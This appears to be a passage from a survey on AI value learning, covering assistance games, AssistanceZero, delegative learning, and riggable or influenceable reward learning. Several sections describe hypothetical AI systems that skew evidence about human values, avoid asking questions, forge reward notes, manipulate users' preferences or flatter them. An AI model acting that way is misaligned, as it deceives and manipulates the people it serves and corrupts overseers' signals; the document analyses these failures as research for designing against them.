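In an assistance game, a human H and an AI A share one reward function, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The table lists the game's components and illustrates them with an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the two players make office supplies.

| Component | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | The stock of paperclips and staples, and the round |
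| 𝒜ᴴ | The human's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples or 1 of each |
| 𝒜ᴬ | The AI's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴬ) | Probability of the next state | New items join the stock |
| Θ | Possible values of θ | All numbers from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) | The shared reward | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀(s, θ) | Probability of each starting state and θ | Every θ is equally likely |
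| γ | Discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

At the start, a state and a θ are drawn at random from P₀, and the human learns θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The AI's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so the AI can't use the rewards to infer θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over P₀. With these policies, the human teaches and the AI learns whenever this increases the shared reward, even though the rules don't require it.

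Cooperative games in which each player has private information are extremely hard to solve. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. It can be treated as a problem for a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the AI an action and the human a rule, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 0.6, and otherwise one of each". This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. The state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| possible states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP with the same expected reward. They also show that the AI can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ.

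With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

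### The paperclip-and-staple game

In the office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the AI watches, and then the AI makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. To find the best policies, we can start with the AI's decision. If m is the mean of θ under the AI's posterior, the expected value is 90m for ninety paperclips and 90(1 − m) for ninety staples. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. The AI should therefore make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between.

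Suppose the AI expects the human to act as if she were alone. Alone, she would make two paperclips if θ is above ½, two staples if it is below ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. When the AI sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ lies between ½ and 1, so m is ¾ and the AI makes ninety paperclips. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes fifty of each.

A human who foresees these responses will compare the total rewards:

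- Two paperclips lead to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51.
- Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).

Making two paperclips is better than making one of each if 92θ > 51, so θ must be above 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same calculation, she should make two staples if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these thresholds she should make one of each, although alone she would do so only if θ were exactly ½. If θ is 0.52, for example, making one of each lowers the value of her own two items by 0.04 but raises the total from 47.84 to 51.

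The AI has no reason to change its responses once it knows that the human uses these thresholds. Two paperclips now imply an m of about 0.78, and one of each still implies ½. Averaged over all values of θ, the players earn 69.27, compared with 69.00 if the human acts as if alone and 69.28 if the AI knows θ from the start. Teaching adds little here because, without it, the AI goes badly wrong only when θ is close to ½, but it gains nearly as much as telling the AI the exact value of θ would.

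The example proves that if an AI expects a person to act as an expert would when working alone, doing so isn't always the person's best response. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break this assumption, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning relies on.

### Teaching and interpreting

A human's choice is pedagogic if she makes it partly to inform the AI. An AI is pragmatic if it takes this purpose into account when interpreting her choices, and literal if it assumes she acts as she would alone.

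Teaching can help even when the AI interprets the human's demonstrations as ordinary expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid, and then the robot has to act by itself from a random position. A human who acts as an expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns about little else. A human who teaches chooses a path by weighing its reward against how well the path represents the features of the reward function, and may visit two good areas instead of one. The robot used ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning throughout, and in tests with 500 random reward functions its regret was lower after the teaching demonstrations.

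Some goals cannot be achieved with a literal AI, whatever the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot build a small structure from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player adds one more. A "wide" structure needs both new blocks at the side, while a "tall" one needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

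Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for "wide", and the human places her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants "wide" would always do this, while someone who wants "tall" could equally well start on top and so would do it half the time. The probability of "wide" therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 · ½) = ⅓.

The robot's posterior probability of "wide" is still below one half, so it places its block on top and completes the tall structure. It also completes the tall structure if the human starts on top. A human who wants the wide structure therefore can't get it whenever the initial probability of "wide" is below ⅓. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she chooses perfectly. Lazarski and Fisac call the limit on the robot's posterior an inference ceiling.

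Their solution uses one round of reasoning about the other player. The robot imagines a human who expects a literal but slightly unreliable robot. If she wants "wide", she starts at the side, because the robot might then place its block at the side too. If she wants "tall", she starts on top, because a robot that sees this is more likely to finish the job correctly. The two goals lead to different first moves, so the robot can interpret a block at the side as a request for the wide structure. This works only because the imagined robot is unreliable. If the literal robot always completed the tall structure, neither first move would be better than the other, and the pragmatic robot could not infer her goal from her choice.

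Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal pair of policies for action-separable games, in which each goal has best signals that no other goal shares and the human loses no reward by signalling. Checking a game and finding the signals takes time proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. The proof assumes that the players become perfectly rational, and the only test is the block example. The paperclip game doesn't qualify, because it has three signals for infinitely many values of θ and the human loses reward by using some of them.

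### When the human doesn't play the assumed strategy

In the block example, we can calculate what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. The table gives the team's average reward if the human wants the wide structure one time in five.

| Robot | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A pragmatic robot does worse with a human who isn't teaching, because half of those who want the tall structure start at the side and the robot takes this as a request for the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac mention that earlier researchers doubted the value of pragmatic robots for this reason, but argue that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome even if the model of the human is inaccurate. This is a good argument for people who use the robot often enough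 to learn how it interprets their actions, but it doesn't help when the evidence is a record of behaviour from before the robot existed.

The paperclip game has a more serious version of this problem, because two paperclips could be the signal for staples. Suppose both players use this reversed code. A human with a θ of 0.9 makes two staples, the AI makes ninety paperclips, and they earn 81.2, slightly less than the 82.8 they would earn with the ordinary code. Neither player gains by switching alone. But if only the AI uses the reversed code, the human makes two paperclips, the AI makes ninety staples, and the total falls to 10.8.

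The AI can't learn which code the human uses by watching her, since a paperclip-lover using the reversed code behaves just like a staple-lover using the ordinary one. This is the same problem as that of the opposite planner and reward function. The assistance game avoids it by assuming that the players agree on their strategies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that such agreement is infeasible with real people, and leave open how two independent players could arrive at matching strategies.

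Even a literal robot can expect too much or too little rationality from the human. In the grid experiment, a robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best path. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a level of rationality between these extremes.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in settings with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Every block that either player correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and every mistake loses 1.

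Laidlaw and colleagues first build a model of the human and keep it fixed. Finding the AI's best response to that model is then a POMDP. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose among them.

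The table shows results with a simulated human, trained to imitate real players, on houses that the AI hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO is rewarded only for the AI's own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the AI might gain by stopping the human from building.

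They also compared eight models of the human with records of five people playing 18 episodes. Models that maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and were far too fast. After five minutes, one had finished 96% of the house, compared with 42% for the real players. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they finished 18% at best. A model that combined imitation and planning predicted actions almost as well and finished 44%. It also produced some of the assistants that worked best with other simulated humans, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

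This assistant then helped real people, who needed significantly fewer building actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate such a helper. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the human removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

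The experiment is good evidence that an AI can handle a huge number of possible goals, and that a realistic model of the human is worth the effort. It is weaker evidence about human values, because the designers already had a collection of houses from which the AI could learn what people tend to build, and they knew that the reward was the number of correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots, with messages as actions and written task descriptions as θ. Another language model, which could see the description, would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions, but it would learn to serve real people only to the extent that the descriptions, the simulated users and the judge resembled them.

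### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for a simpler game with T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts, the AI sees her action but not θ and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The AI then sees the reward.

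Their measure of failure is assistance regret,

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward of the players),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. An α of 1 would compare the players with the best pair in full, but finding that pair is a hard problem. A policy for the AI is like a menu that pairs each human action with a response, from which the human picks the entry that suits her preference. With ten actions each, there are 10¹⁰ possible menus. Additional entries bring diminishing returns, because the human is more likely to have a good option already. Efficient algorithms exist for problems of this kind, but they guarantee only a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best result, or about 63%.

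Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an algorithm for each player that achieves this fraction. The human's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, to give the AI time to adapt. The AI learns separately how to respond to each human action. With α at 1 − 1/e, the players' regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of plan, the rate improves to T^(1/2), which is the best possible up to such factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

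The guarantee is informative only over very long runs. With ten actions for each player, the main term of the T^(3/4) bound is 100 · T^(3/4), even without its logarithmic and constant factors. This exceeds the largest possible total reward until T reaches 100 million. The guarantee also requires the human to follow the prescribed algorithm. The sequence of her preferences must be fixed before play, so her preferences can't depend on what the AI does.

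The model has two more limitations as a method of estimating values. The AI learns from observed rewards as well as behaviour, which makes its task much easier. And since θ can change every round, the AI learns how to respond to signals rather than what the person wants in the long term. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction in which the preference stays the same, which is closer to estimating someone's values.

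### Hidden information on both sides

All these games assume that the human has at least as much information as the AI. This isn't true if, for example, the AI knows what is in two closed boxes and the human can see only their labels. Her actions then depend on her private observations as well as θ, while the AI has private observations of its own. The coordinator's hidden state must therefore include both players' observation histories. If each player can receive ten different observations at every step, each has 100,000 possible histories after five steps. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case in which the AI has private information.

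Related games relax some of the other assumptions. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an AI coach and a learner each have limited observations, and the coach must infer the learner's hidden level of skill. The learner is rewarded for performing well with help, and the coach for how well the learner would perform without it. The standard reduction doesn't apply because the players have different rewards, so Wang and colleagues make the problem manageable by treating a model of the learner as part of the coach's environment. They tested the coach with 33 people who practised racing a simulated drone. After 40 minutes, lap times had fallen by an average of 27.9% with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

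The designers chose the coach's goal, so the AI didn't have to infer whether the learners wanted lasting skill or just a fast lap. An assistance game could represent both wishes by including future skill in the shared reward. But if θ covered only lap times, an AI that estimated θ perfectly might help so much that the learner never improved.

### Handing risky decisions back to the human

An AI that learns by acting can make a mistake it can't undo, but if it avoids everything that might be dangerous, it may never discover what is valuable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) proposes a special case of the assistance game in which the AI can hand any decision to a human advisor. The advisor knows the reward function and how the environment works. The AI knows neither, but it sees the choice the advisor makes. The environment can be of almost any kind, not just a Markov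 decision process.

Kosoy gives an example with three actions. One is a trap that reduces all future rewards to 0, one gives a reward of 0 for the current round, and one gives a reward of 1. The AI knows these three effects but not which action has which effect, so there are six possibilities. It lets the advisor choose for a while, observes which action the advisor takes most often, and then takes that action forever.

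The advisor needs to be much better at avoiding the trap than at choosing between the other two actions. Suppose the AI plans over t rounds and utility runs from 0 to 1. Choosing the trap loses almost all the utility, while wasting a round loses only about 1/t. If the advisor follows a rule like Boltzmann's with reliability β, it chooses the trap with probability about e^(−β), and it is more likely to choose the best action than the useless one by a factor of about e^(β/t). If t is one million and β is 10,000, the advisor would essentially never choose the trap but would take the best action only about 1% more often than the useless one. Acting alone, this advisor would get about half the possible reward. Kosoy's theorem shows that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which is 10,000 in this example, the AI's share of the possible reward approaches 100% as t grows.

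According to a reader's summary of the proof, the exponent comes from two sources of loss. The AI delegates whenever even its best action has an expected loss of more than 1/(β · t^(1/3)), so it loses at most about t^(2/3)/β by acting by itself for about t rounds. It also delegates about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time, which adds another t^(2/3)/β. Both losses shrink to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). Kosoy (2017), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, gives the result in a more usual form, as a regret of order n^(2/3) over n rounds.

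This result partly answers Christiano's doubt that an AI could learn to do better than the person it observes. The AI does far better than its advisor, but only because the theorem assumes that the advisor's most likely action is always the best one, which can't be established from behaviour. This assumption excludes the biscuit-lover who usually fails and anyone who makes a systematic mistake. The AI's prior must also include the true environment, the true reward function and the correct description of how the advisor behaves.

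Kosoy relaxes the requirement that the advisor knows the environment. If the advisor only has beliefs about it, the AI learns to act as well as those beliefs allow, provided that they are well calibrated and the AI regards them as such. She also allows for events that make the advisor unreliable, such as manipulation by the AI. The guarantee still holds if the AI can avoid such events for long enough with little loss, and if the advisor avoids them as though the AI would act as badly as possible afterwards. Kosoy considers the last condition much too strong.

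Her follow-up weakens the main assumption about the advisor, who now only has to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a nearly optimal one. However, it requires that the AI can see the rewards and that the environment is a finite Markov decision process, and the regret bound rises to the order of n^(3/4). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2019), which announces a later version, still describes many of the assumptions as unrealistic. Kosoy points out that even the weaker advisor must be able to avoid every catastrophe, so the model is unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't.

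## When the AI's own actions change the evidence

An AI that shares an environment with a person influences which choices the person faces. It can use this influence to learn more about what the person wants. It can also skew the evidence towards values that are easy to satisfy, or change what the person wants.

### Choosing what the person gets to choose between

In the two-box example, suppose the person has taken the apple from the left box twice. The AI's posterior is then 0.64 for "apple", 0.04 for "biscuit" and 0.32 for "left box". Before the third round, the AI can leave the boxes alone or swap their contents in plain view.

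| The AI | The person takes | Chance of this | "Apple" | "Biscuit" | "Left box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the boxes | Apple, on the left | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Leaves the boxes | Biscuit, on the right | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Swaps the boxes | Apple, on the right | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Swaps the boxes | Biscuit, on the left | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

If the AI leaves the boxes alone, its best guess remains "apple" whatever the person does, and that guess has a 64% chance of being right. If it swaps them, its best guess depends on what the person takes and has a 77% chance of being right. Yet the AI can't predict which way the swap will move its estimate. Averaged over the two possible choices, the probability of "apple" after the swap is still 0.64.

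Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study an AI that can set up many such situations. It shares a reward function with a human but never observes the rewards. At the start of each episode, the AI commits to a policy π_A, and the human sees it before choosing her own. The AI's policy therefore becomes part of her environment. If she takes action b in state s, the probability that she reaches s′ is

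Σ π_A(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

summed over the AI's actions a. In their main example, the AI unlocks doors in a maze, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a floor plan. The human doesn't have to signal anything, as she might in an assistance game. She only has to do what is best in each maze.

They prove that if she chooses perfectly and the AI can create any environment, her behaviour in at least one environment fits only the true reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. The AI can't find this environment without already knowing the reward function, but it can test a guess by creating the environment that would single out the guessed function. If she behaves as predicted there, the guess is right. Rewards in this model depend only on the state, which excludes shaping that no change of environment could reveal.

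Few AIs could rearrange the world this freely, so Kleine Büning and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs less control over it. After each episode, the AI discards the reward functions that don't fit the human's response, picks one of the rest partly at random, and adopts the policy that would be best if that function were correct. A wrong guess tends to produce a maze in which she does something unexpected, and the AI can then rule that guess out. The AI's average regret shrinks to zero, provided that every guess that leads to a bad policy also leads to a wrong prediction about her response. Without that condition, the AI could keep helping badly without ever seeing evidence of it.

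In simulations with a 7 × 7 maze, this AI did much better within a few episodes than one that had seen the human only in the first maze. When the simulated human made random mistakes, records from new mazes were also more useful than further records from the same one. But the simulated human knew the AI's complete policy in advance, and a real person could hardly take in one that covers 392 states.

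### Motivated value selection

Suppose that, after the first two apples, the AI has to stock the person's shelf with either one apple or ten biscuits. It will judge the result by its estimate at that time. Under its present estimate, the apple is worth 0.64 and the biscuits 10 · 0.04 = 0.4. Now suppose the AI can first pay the person to take the biscuit from the right box, and that its learning rule ignores payments. After four paid rounds, the probability of "biscuit" is 0.91 and ten biscuits are worth 9.1. An AI that maximises expected utility under its future estimate will therefore pay, even though it can predict that the person will take the biscuits only for the money. If the learning rule accounted for payments, the paid choices would be very weak evidence and the AI would have little reason to pay for them.

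Armstrong calls such behaviour motivated value selection. The main example in his 2015 paper, adapted from a comedy sketch, is an AI that assigns equal probability to baking cakes being right and to killing people being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Suppose it judges its later actions by the values it will have then, as Dewey's value learner does. Asking then has an expected value of ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2, while causing three deaths without asking has an expected value of ½ · 3 = 1.5, so the AI asks.

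But suppose the AI has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would instead make a great effort to hear the answer. In both cases the AI can predict the answer, but its learning rule updates its values only when somebody gives that answer.

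With ordinary beliefs, Bayes' rule prevents this. The present probability of a hypothesis always equals the average of its possible later probabilities, as it did when the AI swapped the boxes. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every action the AI could take, its present probability for each utility function must equal the average of its possible later probabilities for that function.

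This still leaves a loophole. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, and expects to hear that the right option is the hard one. Hearing this would leave both views at ½ on average but reduce the AI's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He doesn't know how to build an AI that meets this condition, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

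His alternative is to make the AI indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from a utility function u to another one, v, its new utility function becomes

v − E[v] + E[u],

where E[v] is what it expects to achieve under v after the switch, and E[u] is what it would have expected to achieve under u without the switch. If E[u] is 10 and E[v] is 3, the new function is v + 7, which also has an expected value of 10. The AI therefore gains nothing by preventing the switch or bringing it about. But it also has no reason to learn, or to maintain the mechanism that updates its values. And before the switch, it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under u.

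### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact definitions of learning that an AI can't steer. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment μ, such that

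P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

summed over the possible environments. The AI's actions can then help it discover the reward function but can't determine what that function is.

Unriggability is a weaker property. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R be the average of the reward functions after the history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the AI follows. This is close to Armstrong's conservation rule.

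The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Whether this process has either property depends on what the parents might say.

| The parents' answers | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | Yes | Yes |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently of the other | Yes | No |
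| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either one, so the choice of parent doesn't change the answer on average. But when the parents disagree, the career depends on which one the child asks, and no fact about the parents determines which career is right.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that has the same average reward function after every complete history and therefore the same best policies. This substitute can be very artificial. Let R_B be the banker's reward function and R_D the doctor's. In the case of independent answers, if both parents would say "banker", the substitute assigns the child the reward function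 1.5 · R_B − 0.5 · R_D, which neither parent would recommend.

An unriggable process can reverse what the designers intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black in chess, and the designers intend the AI to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can press a switch that makes it want its opponent to win. White has an even chance of being the favoured side with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. The AI will press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would exclude this case, because for any given result of the toss, the switch determines which side the AI favours.

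Riggable processes can make an AI act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The banker reward function gives 10 points and the doctor reward function gives 1, but both give 1 point less if the AI asks the mother. The AI asks her anyway, because it then scores 9 under the banker function, whereas asking the father would score only 1 under the doctor function. Yet each function gives a higher score for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never makes an AI act against every reward function in this way, and that any riggable process would do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

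They also tested a simulated robot that could ask a parent and then collect either money or a stethoscope. In one test, both parents would say "doctor", and the robot had learned this over many episodes. Until it asked, however, its scoring gave equal weight to both careers, so it avoided the parents and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the reward function for "doctor".

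They propose tying the reward function to what would have happened under a fixed policy. An AI that has to maximise whatever reward someone writes down in an hour's time can write the note itself, but forging the note achieves nothing if the AI has to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched it on. A robot that used the answer it would have heard if it had gone to the mother collected the stethoscope at once and scored 0.9.

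Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the AI runs, so designers who want this protection have to get the process right in advance. Uninfluenceability also stops the AI only from steering its estimate of people's values, not from manipulating the people themselves. For example, an AI that is certain from the start that people value only smiling can't change its estimate, but it has a strong incentive to give them drugs that make them smile.

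The posterior in the two-box example is uninfluenceable if the person's utility function is fixed before the AI acts and the likelihood correctly accounts for the AI's own actions. The first condition fails whenever people's values change, and the second fails if the likelihood ignores payments.

### When the values themselves change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant must decide which request to follow. If its training rewarded her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health earns more reward than encouraging good habits.

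One model adds a person's changing mental state θ to the Markov decision process. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) allows the AI's action a to change θ as well as the state of the world s. If no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have, the model doesn't determine what the AI should do.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change a person's values. Two of their examples show the difficulty. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure scores −100 under his original values, and each later one scores 100 under his new values. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being one.

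| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at that step | Converts Bob if the AI plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person's own at the end | Converts Bob even if the AI plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person's own at the start | Can lock in early values, and keeps Derek in a life he dislikes |
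| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out improving on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at that step, if the AI leaves the course of their values unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's own, one step at a time | Shows clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later |
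| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the person's values |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the AI's policy below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Several proposals described earlier resemble entries in this table. PreDCA has the initial-reward objective, because it pursues the values its user had just before the AI existed. Derek's case shows that such an AI can still change people's values as a side effect of serving them. The envelope that someone would have filled in without the AI has the same weakness as the natural-shifts objective. Carroll and colleagues say that training current recommender systems on clicks resembles the real-time objective. They say that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final-reward objective, which may help explain why chatbots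 flatter their users.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem. A longer horizon gives it more time to make up for any reward lost in changing someone's values. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that a real-time AI with a long enough horizon will always change them if the new values offer a higher average reward. A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but leaves delayed harms, such as those of clickbait, out of the AI's planning.

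Treating θ as another fact about the world, with a single reward function that takes it into account, doesn't avoid the choice of objective. The designers must still decide whether to score an action that changes θ by the old θ or the new one. Using the old one leads back to the real-time objective. They can't make this decision from the mathematics, because the same numbers could describe piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, which most people would approve of.

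The examples are tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The failure of eight objectives also does not prove that no better one exists. But Carroll and colleagues give the AI every reward function and the exact effects of its actions on them, so more evidence about the person would not remove the difficulty.

An AI also has to work out whether someone's values have changed at all. Existing methods of inferring rewards pick up moods, appetites and false beliefs along with values. For example, someone may refuse a second breakfast because they are full, not because they have stopped liking breakfast. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral judgements that shift over time, argues that an AI needs to know the cause of a shift before deciding whether to follow it. Earlier answers may be the better guide if people have stopped considering all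 the information in front of them, but later answers are better if people have been working out what they think. The record of choices could be the same in both cases, so here too behaviour alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for aiming at whatever preferences they currently infer, because this ignores changes in the user or in society. It cites Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat regulating AI's influence on preferences as the central task. That would make the influence explicit, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

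*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with an AI, so the AI helps to produce the signals it learns from. If this is right, even swapping the boxes may shape a preference as well as reveal it. Someone who had never thought about why they reached to the left might see the apple move, decide that they care about apples, and keep choosing them. The AI would become more confident in "apple", and its estimate would be correct, but its own experiment would have helped to create the preference.

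## What counts as a successful inference

Researchers use at least six tests of whether a value estimate is correct, and an estimate can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What it needs for comparison | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | More choices in the same surroundings | Different values that lead to the same choices there |
| Predicting behaviour in new environments | Choices after the surroundings change | Rival values that lead to the same choices everywhere |
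| Recovering the true function up to an equivalence class | The true function | Whether the remaining errors do any harm |
| A small distance from the true function | The true function and the effects of actions | Differences that matter only in other environments |
| Low regret | The true utility of what the AI does | Errors that the AI's present options don't expose |
| Endorsement by the person | The person's own judgement | Anything the person can't see or has misunderstood |

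Measuring recovery, distance or regret exactly requires knowing the true utility function, so researchers can do it only for simulated people, whose values they have chosen themselves.

### Low regret without identification

After the fixed version of the two-box example, the AI had probabilities of 0.66 for "apple", 0.01 for "biscuit" and 0.33 for "left box", so it hadn't identified what the person wants. But suppose it now has to give the person either the apple from the left box or the biscuit from the right one. The apple satisfies both "apple" and "left box", so its expected utility is 0.66 + 0.33 = 0.99.

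If someone swaps the contents, the AI can offer only an apple from the right box or a biscuit from the left one. The apple now has an expected utility of 0.66, and the biscuit has 0.01 + 0.33 = 0.34. An AI that knew the true function could score 1 in either situation. The expected regret is therefore 0.01 before the swap and 0.34 after it, although the AI's beliefs haven't changed.

Low regret in one set of situations is enough for an AI that will never face any others. The regret bounds for assistance games and for delegating to an advisor are guarantees of this kind, and an AI can meet them without working out what the person wants in general.

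### The limits of predicting behaviour

An AI might predict a person's choices well in familiar surroundings but badly elsewhere, even if it knows their utility function exactly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an observer who sees an agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the agent's model of how the world works. They focus mainly on AI systems, but their theorems cover anything that maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the environment where the observer watches it.

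In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, A works for everyone and B for half. Among the other 60%, each works for a third. The AI therefore prefers A. If every patient also takes a drug that guarantees good blood pressure, the AI may no longer choose A. Patients whose blood pressure was already good may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness, so the data don't show how the rest would respond to either treatment after taking the drug.

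The first group gives A an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In the AI's model, the second group could add from −0.6 to 0.6, so A's total advantage could be from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data equally well. After the drug, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20% in one model, while A works for 40% and B for 80% in the other. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict its choice.

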